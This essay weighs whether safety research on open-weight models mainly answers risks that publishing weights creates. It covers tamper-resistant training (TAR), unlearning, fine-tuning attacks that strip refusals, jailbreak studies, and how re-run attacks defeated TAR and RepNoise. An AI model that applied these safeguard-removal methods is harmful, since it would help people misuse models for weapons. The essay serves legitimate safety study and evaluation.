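# Does Safety Research on Open-Weight AI Models Mainly Address Risks That Open Release Creates?

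## Open and closed weights, and the research in dispute

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download. Supporters of publishing weights often say that it helps safety research because outsiders can look inside a model and alter it, not just send it questions over the internet. Critics object that much of this research deals with dangers that publication itself creates. For example, work on stopping strangers from retraining a model would hardly matter if the weights stayed closed, since strangers cannot retrain a model without its weights. The dispute matters to funders choosing which safety projects to pay for, and to developers and policymakers deciding how much the research benefit should count in favour of a release.

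### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a large file of numbers and a fairly short program that uses them to run the model. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's performance on its training tasks. The finished numbers, called weights, are the part that is hard to replace. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that other developers can easily write their own program to run a model once they have its weights and basic design.

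Running a model also costs far less than making one. Seger and colleagues estimated that Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could run it on two rented processors for about $4 an hour. But the largest current models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and retrain, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI.

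A company can offer access to a model in several ways that fall between keeping it internal and letting anyone download it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists them in order of access. The company may offer the model only through an app, through an API that lets programmers send it requests from their own software, or through a fine-tuning API, as OpenAI does for GPT-5, that lets customers adapt the model on the company's servers. In all these cases the company keeps the weights, and the model counts as closed. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights do not release the training code and data.

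Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to turn a raw predictor of text into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then has the model produce its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Refusal training uses the same methods to teach a model to decline dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. The model learns from examples of refusals or is rewarded for refusing. This stores a tendency to refuse in the weights, which further training can weaken. Refusal training also leaves knowledge in place, so a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still contain everything needed for the explanation.

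### Built-in and external safeguards

Built-in safeguards are protections in the model's weights. A developer can train the model to refuse requests, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove dangerous knowledge after training. External safeguards operate outside the model. The most common are classifiers, programs that label text as safe or unsafe and can block a prompt before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI combines built-in and external safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

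The difference matters once somebody runs a private copy. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came with a content filter, and Seger and colleagues report that users could remove it by deleting a single line of code, without changing the weights. Removing a safeguard built into the weights takes at least some fine-tuning, which requires suitable examples, computing time and some skill. Researchers have to determine by experiment how much of each is needed.

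A closed developer can keep its filters running and see how people use the model because every request passes through its servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that the developer can therefore check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules of use. Tse and colleagues add that it can limit how many requests a customer makes and revoke the account of anyone who abuses the service. A closed developer has some chance of noticing a user who repeatedly asks how to culture a dangerous bacterium, but the publisher of an open-weight model has none, because the conversation takes place on a machine it cannot monitor.

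A closed developer can also correct its mistakes after release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. By OpenAI's account, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Casper and colleagues say outside evaluation identified the problem, while OpenAI mentions user feedback and its own internal signals. The company's tests before launch had mostly looked good, so the fault came to light only in real use, but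 the company could still undo it for everyone within days.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI could not have taken this release back. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune away the model's refusals and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or "to revoke access". The two cases are not quite parallel, since nobody had found a fault in gpt-oss that called for a recall, but they show that prevention has to happen before open weights are released. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harmful purposes itself before publication, to learn what an attacker might get out of it while there was still time to act on the answer.

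After releasing a model's weights, the publisher can still release an improved version, and hosting sites can take the model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse. But existing copies go on working, and the publisher cannot make anyone install the improvement. Seger and colleagues observed that the incentives to update differ from those for ordinary software. A security update for a web browser protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update for a model often removes an ability, giving users who wanted that ability good reason to keep the old version.

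Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. That is slightly too strong, because their own discussion of data filtering shows that a model also continues to lack knowledge it never acquired, until someone supplies it. Clever prompts can defeat the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can use fine-tuning APIs to override a closed model's refusals. The company can at least inspect the training examples that customers upload.

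### The three disputed lines of research

After a model's weights are published, its built-in safeguards are most of the protection that remains, so researchers study how to make them last and when they fail. Three parts of this research are in dispute.

Research on tamper resistance looks for ways to train a model so that its safeguards are harder to undo. Tampering is any change to a model's weights, or to the intermediate values it computes while running, that alters its behaviour. One method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights until the attack has little effect. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to increase the resources an attacker needs, which researchers measure in training steps, data or money.

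*Robust unlearning.* Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Robust unlearning has to withstand attempts to bring the knowledge back, because a method might only hide the knowledge rather than delete it.

Researchers study fine-tuning attacks by carrying them out. They fine-tune a model that has safeguards, using harmful examples or sometimes ordinary ones, and then measure which refusals it has lost and which dangerous abilities it has gained.

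Casper and colleagues treat all three as work with "distinct implications" for open-weight models. They concede less to the objection than that phrase might suggest, because they define it narrowly. A safeguard qualifies if it can apply to an open release and users cannot trivially disable it, and such a safeguard can still be useful to a closed developer. They also mention that several of the attack studies they cite used fine-tuning APIs.

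### The claim that safety research needs open weights

The objection is a reply to a claim that supporters of open release were already making forcefully in 2023, partly through a thought experiment. They imagined that a decree in 2019 had banned publishing the weights of new large models. The last big open language model would have been BERT, which Google released in 2018. GPT-2, Stable Diffusion and Llama would have stayed inside the companies that made them. Some research would have continued on BERT and older image-recognition networks. But outsiders would have lost nearly all of the recent interpretability research on language models, which tries to work out from a model's internal values how it arrives at its answers. They would also have missed the burst of experiments after Llama's release, in which academics and hobbyists tried training methods that almost no one outside the large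 laboratories had used before.

Two further arguments supported the thought experiment. The first was that the biggest companies had perhaps 50 people each working on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and interpretability, a few hundred in total, while universities and the open-source community had many times more people able to contribute and a wider range of ideas. The second was that closing the weights would slow safety research more than it would slow the general advance of AI, because someone building a product can usually manage with an API, but someone studying a model's internal workings cannot.

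Supporters who argued this way did so on the condition that open models remained well behind the leading closed ones. The gap has since shrunk. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and a month later Casper and colleagues cited estimates of 6 to 12 months.

The thought experiment gives good reason to think that open models have mattered to safety research, but it is a weaker guide to the next release, for two reasons. GPT-2 was far too limited to be dangerous, so its usefulness to researchers is weak evidence about whether they need the weights of the most capable models. The imagined decree also leaves researchers with no access to newer models, whereas a developer can choose among several kinds of access.

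Seger and colleagues took up that second point in the same year. They agreed that a lack of access was holding safety research back and that publishing weights would help, but judged publication "not necessary for all safety research". Testing what a model can do often requires only sending it prompts and reading the answers. Alignment research usually requires fine-tuning, which a company can offer through an API, although some experts complained that existing services gave them too little information about the underlying model to draw firm conclusions. Interpretability research requires full or nearly full access, but Seger and colleagues did not expect it to benefit soon from the release of the most capable models, because existing methods could not handle models that large and many outside researchers lacked the computers to run them.

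They proposed two alternatives, research APIs with broader permissions for trusted users and downloads restricted to researchers whom the developer has vetted. Weights shared through restricted downloads can still leak, as Meta's already had. Meta gave the weights of the first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it approved, and they were on the internet within about a week.

Parts of that assessment are out of date. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. This weakens the argument that outsiders could do little with large models. Closed models, meanwhile, have become less informative in at least one respect. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now several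 years old, lets researchers see the probability it assigns to a word of their choosing, and that none exposes its internal states. Open weights provide both, but they still fall short for some purposes, since questions about how training data shapes behaviour often require the data itself or copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

Despite these changes, Seger and colleagues' basic point still holds that what a researcher needs depends on the question. Public advocates tend to make broader claims. In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories argued that open weights allow a wider community to examine how models behave,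 find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Closed developers may benefit from this work too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that they frequently adopt techniques first developed on open-weight models. A better method for reading a model's internal states would plainly be useful to them, but it is less obvious how they would use a better defence against people who have downloaded the weights.

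## What the objection claims and how to test it

The objection comes from that doubt. No one appears to have published it as a complete argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from several related positions, not the stated view of any one critic.

1. Supporters of publishing weights count the safety research that follows as a benefit of publication.
2. Much of that research, namely the work on tamper resistance, robust unlearning and fine-tuning attacks, deals with release-created risks, meaning risks that would be absent or much smaller if the developer had kept the weights.
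3. A developer that keeps its weights can handle the same risks with filters, monitoring and account bans, so it has little use for the research.
4. Reducing a harm that a decision causes makes the decision less costly, but the reduction is not a benefit of the decision.
5. Research on these three subjects should therefore not count in favour of publishing weights.

The same reasoning applies to a company that dams a river above a town and may then have to build a flood wall to protect the houses below. Once the dam exists, the town should want the wall, but the company cannot list the wall among its reasons for building the dam.

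Supporters of open release do make the claim that the objection attacks, including in the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied to the letter within days that open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that the opposite seemed at least as likely. His point is close to the objection, but he doubts that publishing weights helps people build safeguards, whereas someone making the objection can accept that it does and still ask who would have needed those safeguards without open release.

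Researchers who work on built-in safeguards often give open release as their reason. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced a training method called TAR, argues that developers need new approaches to release open-weight models safely because a few steps of fine-tuning can remove existing safeguards. *DETER* (2026), which covers suppressing a dangerous subject during a model's initial training, also assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them.

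The premise about closed developers has weaker support. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, confirms that closed developers have external safeguards, but not that these are good enough to make built-in safeguards unnecessary. Most of the dispute depends on whether they are.

### The separate claim that built-in safeguards are futile

Some critics say that nobody will ever make safeguards that survive in open weights. The essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* makes a careful case for similar pessimism about biological weapons. It compares safeguards by the number of fine-tuning steps they withstand before the dangerous ability returns. Ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps, while TAR lasts for hundreds on a model with 8 billion weights. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, as *Deep Ignorance*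 (2025) did, protected models with about 7 billion weights for up to 10,000 steps. The essay estimates that those 10,000 steps would cost an attacker about $200.

The cost of removing a safeguard also falls every year. The essay uses estimates from the research group Epoch that each year a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together these cut the cost by a factor of about 4.2 a year, or 74 over three years. A safeguard meant to hold off an attacker with $10,000 for three years would therefore have to cost about $700,000 to break today. There is also a ceiling, because no attacker will spend more on removing a safeguard than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch, and that cost is falling too. The author admits that the $200 figure comes from small models and that protection might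 grow with a model's size.

The objection would stand even if the research succeeded completely. A safeguard that nobody could remove would take away a harm that the release had introduced, leaving people about as safe as they were before it.

The two claims also lead to different advice. Someone who thinks built-in safeguards are futile has reason to stop funding them. Someone who accepts the objection may want to fund more of them, because people are already misusing open models, without treating the work as a reason to publish the next model.

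### How much safety research on open weights concerns release

The broad version of the objection is that most safety research on open-weight models addresses risks that open release creates. The narrow version is that only the research on tamper resistance, robust unlearning and fine-tuning attacks does. Both are claims about what researchers study. The claim that such research should not count in favor of open release is about how to weigh harms and benefits, and it could be true even if both versions were false.

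Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Three concern the choice of training data, three concern tamper-resistant training and unlearning, and four concern testing models under tampering. The other six concern releasing models in stages and tracing copies and modified versions afterwards. The list includes only problems with distinct implications for open weights, so it cannot show how large a part of safety research they make up. It therefore supports the broad version less than it first seems to. Casper and colleagues left out ordinary safety fine-tuning, content moderation tools and tests that use only prompts and answers, although all of these matter for open models too.

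They also describe research on safety tools specific to open-weight models as limited. This counts against the broad version, though "limited" is relative, and the same paper cites more than twenty proposals for making unlearning or other safeguards resist tampering. Developers report using very little of this research. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. None of it mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss's documentation reported tests with harmful fine-tuning.

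A count of papers that separated research on release-created risks from other safety research would settle the question, but none has been published. The closest is in *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts AI safety papers by subject. Work on interpretability and on understanding models fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 per cent. That 60 per cent includes defences against manipulative prompts, which closed developers need just as much, and the count does not record whether the models in each paper were open or closed. It therefore does not measure the share of research that release makes necessary.

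Individual projects at least show the range of work that researchers do on open weights:

- *Interpretability.* Casper and colleagues cite work by the company Goodfire on DeepSeek's R1. How a model represents ideas internally is a question about closed models as well.
- *Alignment.* Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its own Claude models, released an open-source copy of a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that others can practise finding it.
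- *Evaluation.* The researchers behind *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 56 kinds of jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. Two of the three safest were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The study also covered eight commercial models and found a danger in services that let users write the opening words of the model's answer, which is a lesson for companies that run such services.

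In a talk also titled *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the speaker said that much of the work on defending language models against hostile prompts would have been impossible without Meta's Llama models. This testimony is useful because the speaker works on one of the disputed subjects and credits open weights with progress on a different one. The evaluation study is weaker support for publishing weights, since it used 4.6 million API requests and researchers can send prompts to closed models in the same way. It still counts against the broad version of the objection, because open release does not create the risk of jailbreaks.

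On this evidence, the broad version is unproven and probably false. The narrow version is harder to judge because the same work can serve both open and closed developers. For example, Amodei's statement mentions a method from AE Studio and Anthropic as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that method as a way to give or refuse users access to dangerous knowledge, based on their needs and how much the developer trusts them. A closed developer could also use the method for this purpose.

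Stephen Casper has also given both reasons for working on tampering. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he told safety researchers that they might need to do more about the risks of open models. The summary of another of his talks, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, describes resistance to tampering as a key objective for both open and closed models. A researcher's stated motive is therefore a poor guide to who can use the result. Each of the three subjects needs to be tested separately by asking whether a developer that never published its weights would still have a good reason to fund the work.

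### Counting the costs and benefits

The claim that such research does not count in favour of release can be written in symbols. Suppose that publishing a model adds an expected harm H compared with keeping it closed. Expected harm is the average harm over the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, so a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10 deaths. If research on built-in safeguards prevents a fraction r of this harm, publication adds an expected harm of (1 − r)H.

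The prevented harm, rH, is a good reason to do the research once the model is public, but not a reason to release the model, because without the release there would have been no such harm to prevent.

An analyst can start with the full harm H and subtract rH, or start with the reduced harm (1 − r)H, and get the same answer. But an analyst who records (1 − r)H as the harm from release and then adds rH as a benefit of safeguards research counts rH twice.

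The research may also be worth something to a world in which the developer keeps its weights. Call that worth v. If the developer publishes, the research is worth rH + v altogether, and the share of its worth that depends on publication is

rH / (rH + v).

The share is 100 per cent when v is zero, and the research is then like the wall below the dam. When v is much larger than rH, the share is close to zero, and calling the research a response to open release would be misleading.

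A worked example can take H from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025). Greenblatt estimated that releasing open-weight models good enough to give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. Filtering virology out of the training data, or robustly unlearning it, might make the risk two or three times lower. Greenblatt put question marks after both numbers and noted that a would-be terrorist could fine-tune the model on the missing material.

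If the risk halves, r is one half, so safeguards prevent 50,000 expected deaths a year and release still causes 50,000. If the risk falls to a third, safeguards prevent about 67,000 and release causes about 33,000. Counting the prevented deaths twice would make release appear to cause no deaths in the first case and to save about 33,000 lives a year in the second, even though every death in the calculation results from releasing the models.

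Greenblatt gives no figure for v. The values in the table are only illustrations, in the same unit of expected deaths prevented each year.

| Worth of the research without release (v) | Share that depends on release, if safeguards halve the risk | Share that depends on release, if they cut it to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 57% |
| 200,000 | 20% | 25% |

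A funder can use the share to see how much of a project's value would disappear if developers stopped publishing weights. A high share doesn't mean the research is poor. For a given v, the share is higher when the safeguards work better, because they prevent more of the harm that release adds.

A developer deciding whether to release a model should instead weigh the remaining harm, (1 − r)H, against the benefits that would not occur without the release. Even v counts as such a benefit only if researchers needed the new weights to do the work, and often they do not. *Deep Ignorance* used models trained from scratch, and any study of suppressing knowledge during a model's first training, as in *DETER*, has to do something similar. Results from small models may carry over poorly to the largest ones, so a new release could still help researchers check them.

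### Greenblatt's case for tolerating release

Greenblatt did not conclude that people should fight such releases, and the reasons show which research benefits can survive the objection.

In this argument, 100,000 deaths a year, valued at $1 million to $10 million each, cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that through ordinary use, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than the same models would if companies offered them only as a service. Greenblatt doubted that they would.

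The deciding benefits come from research on a different danger, the loss of human control over far more capable AI systems. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies fine-tune a model however they like, work with a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, and examine the model's internal values. Greenblatt also expected open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might reduce the risks of an AI takeover and of a small group using AI to seize power. Greenblatt treats filtering and unlearning only as ways to make release less deadly, never as benefits of release, and so already counts benefits the way the objection requires.

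The stakes in the essay are large enough for a small research benefit to outweigh the deaths. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of people. That is 1.6 billion of the about 8 billion people alive. Open models would offset 100,000 deaths if they lowered that total by one part in 16,000.

Greenblatt did not try to show in full that open weights would do so, and the same arithmetic can work against release. If open weights raised the expected deaths from takeover by one part in 16,000, for example by helping outsiders make AI more capable, the expected deaths from release would double. Greenblatt thought that open weights probably do help outsiders in this way, and that this is probably bad. The conclusion therefore depends on the difference between two effects that nobody has measured.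 Greenblatt called the benefit uncertain, declined to campaign for release on that basis, and described the deaths release would cause as "a large tax in blood".

One commenter on the essay looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large models, V3 and R1, and found little. Researchers were using much smaller models, with 8 or 32 billion weights. If that is typical, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models, which will become dangerous later than large ones. Someone replied that people also use a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger ones. Casper and colleagues cite two works on R1, so some researchers do use a large model, but that is weak evidence of how many do.

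Greenblatt also argued that the benefits of release would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Greenblatt expected release to probably become harmful on balance once models could either make AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast or copy and sustain themselves without human help. Greenblatt wrote this in 2025, so anyone applying the argument to a new model has to check whether it has already passed either threshold.

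H is also in doubt. Greenblatt's estimate rests mainly on pandemics like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people by the essay's count, and on open models raising the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase has to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics have to be deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt did stress that the distribution of deaths has a long tail, meaning that rare, very large disasters account for much of the average.

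In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gave reasons to expect fewer deaths at first in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that most bioterrorists are incompetent, and that the median death toll of the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero. He expected AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then panic and ban open weights. He acknowledged that AI might improve so fast that no small attack comes first.

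Alexander's figure does not refute Greenblatt's, because the median can be zero while rare disasters make the average high. The ban would also come too late for the copies already in circulation. Still, if H were lower, release would do less harm and research on built-in safeguards would have less to prevent, so more of any value that research had would have to come from v.

An older forum post, *Thoughts on open source AI*, proposes bringing H close to zero before release. The developer could publish a model only after someone had established what new harms it makes possible and helped society protect itself against them, for example by making companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders. The author, who endorsed the post only about halfway, thought that Meta's Llama 2 already met this standard because it enabled no significant new harms, and that its release had been good for alignment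 research. The objection hardly applies in such a case, because the release creates little harm for anyone to study.

### Four comparisons

H and v both depend on what would happen if the developer did not publish, so anyone judging the objection has to choose among four alternatives.

In the first case, nobody publishes a model of similar ability. Greenblatt makes this comparison and also assumes that the closed models have good safeguards against misuse for biological weapons. The objection is strongest here, because H is at its largest and v includes only what the research is worth to closed developers whose defences hold. A government may be able to bring this situation about with a rule for all developers, but a single company cannot.

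A company can usually decide only whether to release its own model, and others will keep publishing theirs either way. H then covers only the harm that one more open model adds. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much extra risk open-weight models pose even compared with closed ones. v grows, because safeguards research can also protect other developers' models. Both sides can make the mistake of switching between comparisons. A supporter who says that a release does little harm because similar models are already available should not credit it with research that those models already make possible. An opponent who blames the release for creating a need for safeguards has to explain why existing models had not already created that need.

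The third alternative is a closed model with a fine-tuning API. Some fine-tuning attacks are possible through the API without open release, so research on them may have a considerable v. The size of v depends on whether the developer can catch harmful training examples before using them.

Finally, someone may steal a closed model's weights. The signatories of the July 2026 letter pointed out that outsiders can breach closed models too. A thief can then run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, just as someone who downloads an open model can. The value of built-in safeguards in this case depends on how likely theft is, what the thief wants to do with the model, and whether the safeguards would delay the thief long enough to matter.

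## Whether tamper-resistant training is worth having in a closed model

The objection looks strongest against tamper-resistant training, since outsiders cannot alter weights they do not have. The best-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues released in 2024 and published in final form in 2025. A closed developer considering TAR would need to know how much protection it adds and how much ability the model loses.

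### How TAR works

TAR starts with a finished model and adds an ordinary safeguard, which does not yet have to resist tampering. To block dangerous knowledge, the researchers trained the model to produce random internal values when given text on the dangerous subject, so that it could no longer use what it had learned. To block harmful requests, they started with a model that already had refusal training.

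The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove by practising against simulated attacks. For dangerous knowledge it runs for 750 rounds, and each round has four parts:

1. The training program attacks the current model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples.
2. At several points along the attack, the program measures how much of the safeguard is left.
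3. The program goes back to the weights from before the attack and measures how well that model handles ordinary text.
4. It changes those earlier weights slightly, in a direction that should leave more of the safeguard standing after the next attack while preserving ordinary ability.

Researchers call the simulated attack the inner loop and the change to the earlier weights the outer update. Over all the rounds, the program searches for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

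λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is a penalty that grows as less of the safeguard survives. L_retain is a penalty for losing ordinary ability, which combines the model's error in predicting ordinary text with a measure of how far its internal values on that text have moved since the second stage began. The two λs set how heavily each penalty counts. For biology and cybersecurity, L_TR counted four times as heavily as L_retain.

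Calculating exactly how a small change in the starting weights would affect a whole attack would take too much computing. TAR approximates this by calculating how the attacked weights should change and applying that change to the weights from before the attack.

The choice of L_TR makes a large difference. The researchers got better results by maximising entropy than by the more obvious choice of maximising the attacker's training error. Entropy is highest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next word, and by the end of training with this objective, the attacked model stayed close to pure guessing through all 64 steps. The model trained to maximise error learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of the attack and a low one afterwards.

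### Results and costs

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25 per cent right. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, leaving out the subjects closest to the blocked one. The researchers then attacked each model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long.

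The table compares TAR with the unprotected model and with RMU, an existing unlearning method that has no special resistance to tampering. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Subject and model | General knowledge | Dangerous knowledge before attack | Dangerous knowledge after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, unprotected | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
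| Biology, TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry, unprotected | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity, unprotected | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The attacks undid most of RMU's effect but, on average, little of TAR's. Even so, six of the 26 attacks on the biology safeguard brought the score above 50 per cent, and the most successful reached 68 per cent, almost the level of the unprotected model. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

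TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The September 2024 version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". It reported 28 test attacks, most of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000. The final version changed "thousands" to "hundreds", and its usual test attack was 500 steps long. Its abstract concluded only that progress on tamper resistance is possible, whereas the earlier abstract had called it "a tractable problem".

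Tamirisa and colleagues report two mistakes found after the first release. The ordinary text they used to preserve the model's general ability contained a significant amount of the material TAR should have blocked. As a result, the model still revealed some of its dangerous knowledge when the wording around a question changed. A fault in a software library also caused the test attacks to present their examples in orders already used during training. With new orders, the protection still held for 500 steps in nearly all the attacks, but at 1,000 steps it varied between runs.

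The average loss in general knowledge hardly changed between the versions, from 11.7 points in the 2024 version to 10.6 in the final one. The 2024 version called the loss "a modest trade-off", and readers have to calculate the average from its scores, whereas the final version states the figure.

### The durability study

Researchers at Princeton and Google (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had found both problems by testing the public TAR models. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also covers RepNoise, a defence that trains a model to turn its internal values for harmful questions into noise. RepNoise's designers had reported that their model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues tested each defence against the general kind of attack it was meant to withstand, but varied the details.

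The first new tests repeated the original attacks five times, each time with the examples in a different random order. TAR's designers had reported that two of these attacks on the biology safeguard failed completely and a third brought the score to about 45 per cent. In the new tests, the best of the five runs passed 60 per cent for all three. With RepNoise, the best run left the model about as harmful as one without the defence in two of the three settings tested. The best run matters more than the average because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the most successful result.

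Attacks also worked more reliably when Qi and colleagues ran them with a widely used training program instead of the designers' own. With small changes to the settings, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed succeeded consistently, with no noticeable increase in computing. Even without fine-tuning, the first public TAR model's biology score rose from about 25 per cent to more than 45 per cent when the researchers changed the format of the questions and read its full answers. A corrected model no longer had that weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

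The study found a much larger loss of ability than MMLU alone had shown. The corrected TAR model's score fell from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent on school-level mathematics problems and from 54.7 to 21.1 per cent on programming problems. The model also answered more harmful requests on other subjects, with the share rising from 4.3 to 18.8 per cent on one benchmark.

Qi and colleagues doubt that either defence removes knowledge. TAR's protection seemed to depend on fine-tuning becoming unstable in its first few steps, which damaged the model before it could recover the dangerous knowledge. That knowledge largely came back after fine-tuning on harmless text that contained none of it. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour.

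Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, while the final version reports steady protection for 500. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim of protection for thousands of steps than against the claim of protection for hundreds. The narrower claim still needs qualifying, since several attacks in TAR's own final tests succeeded. Qi and colleagues also criticise the use of averages. Of the 28 attacks in the 2024 version, 20 were variations of one approach on the same data. Only two were of the type that reliably broke TAR, so they barely affected the average.

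They advise designers of safeguards to claim less and state exactly what they have tested, as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. Designers could likewise name the kinds of fine-tuning their safeguards cover, repeat every attack and report the worst result. Under such a rule, a safeguard that only prevents people from removing protections by accident would still count as progress.

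### Evidence from 2026

Later testing has supported the narrower claim. Casper and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the best tamper resistance found by anyone other than a method's own designers was "only around several hundred steps". Designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues think resistance could be improved, for instance by training against a wider range of attacks or starting during a model's initial training, but they allow that there may be a limit to how deeply any later training can remove what a model has learned.

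Several hundred training steps are a small obstacle, since even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might delay an attacker longer, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows by how much.

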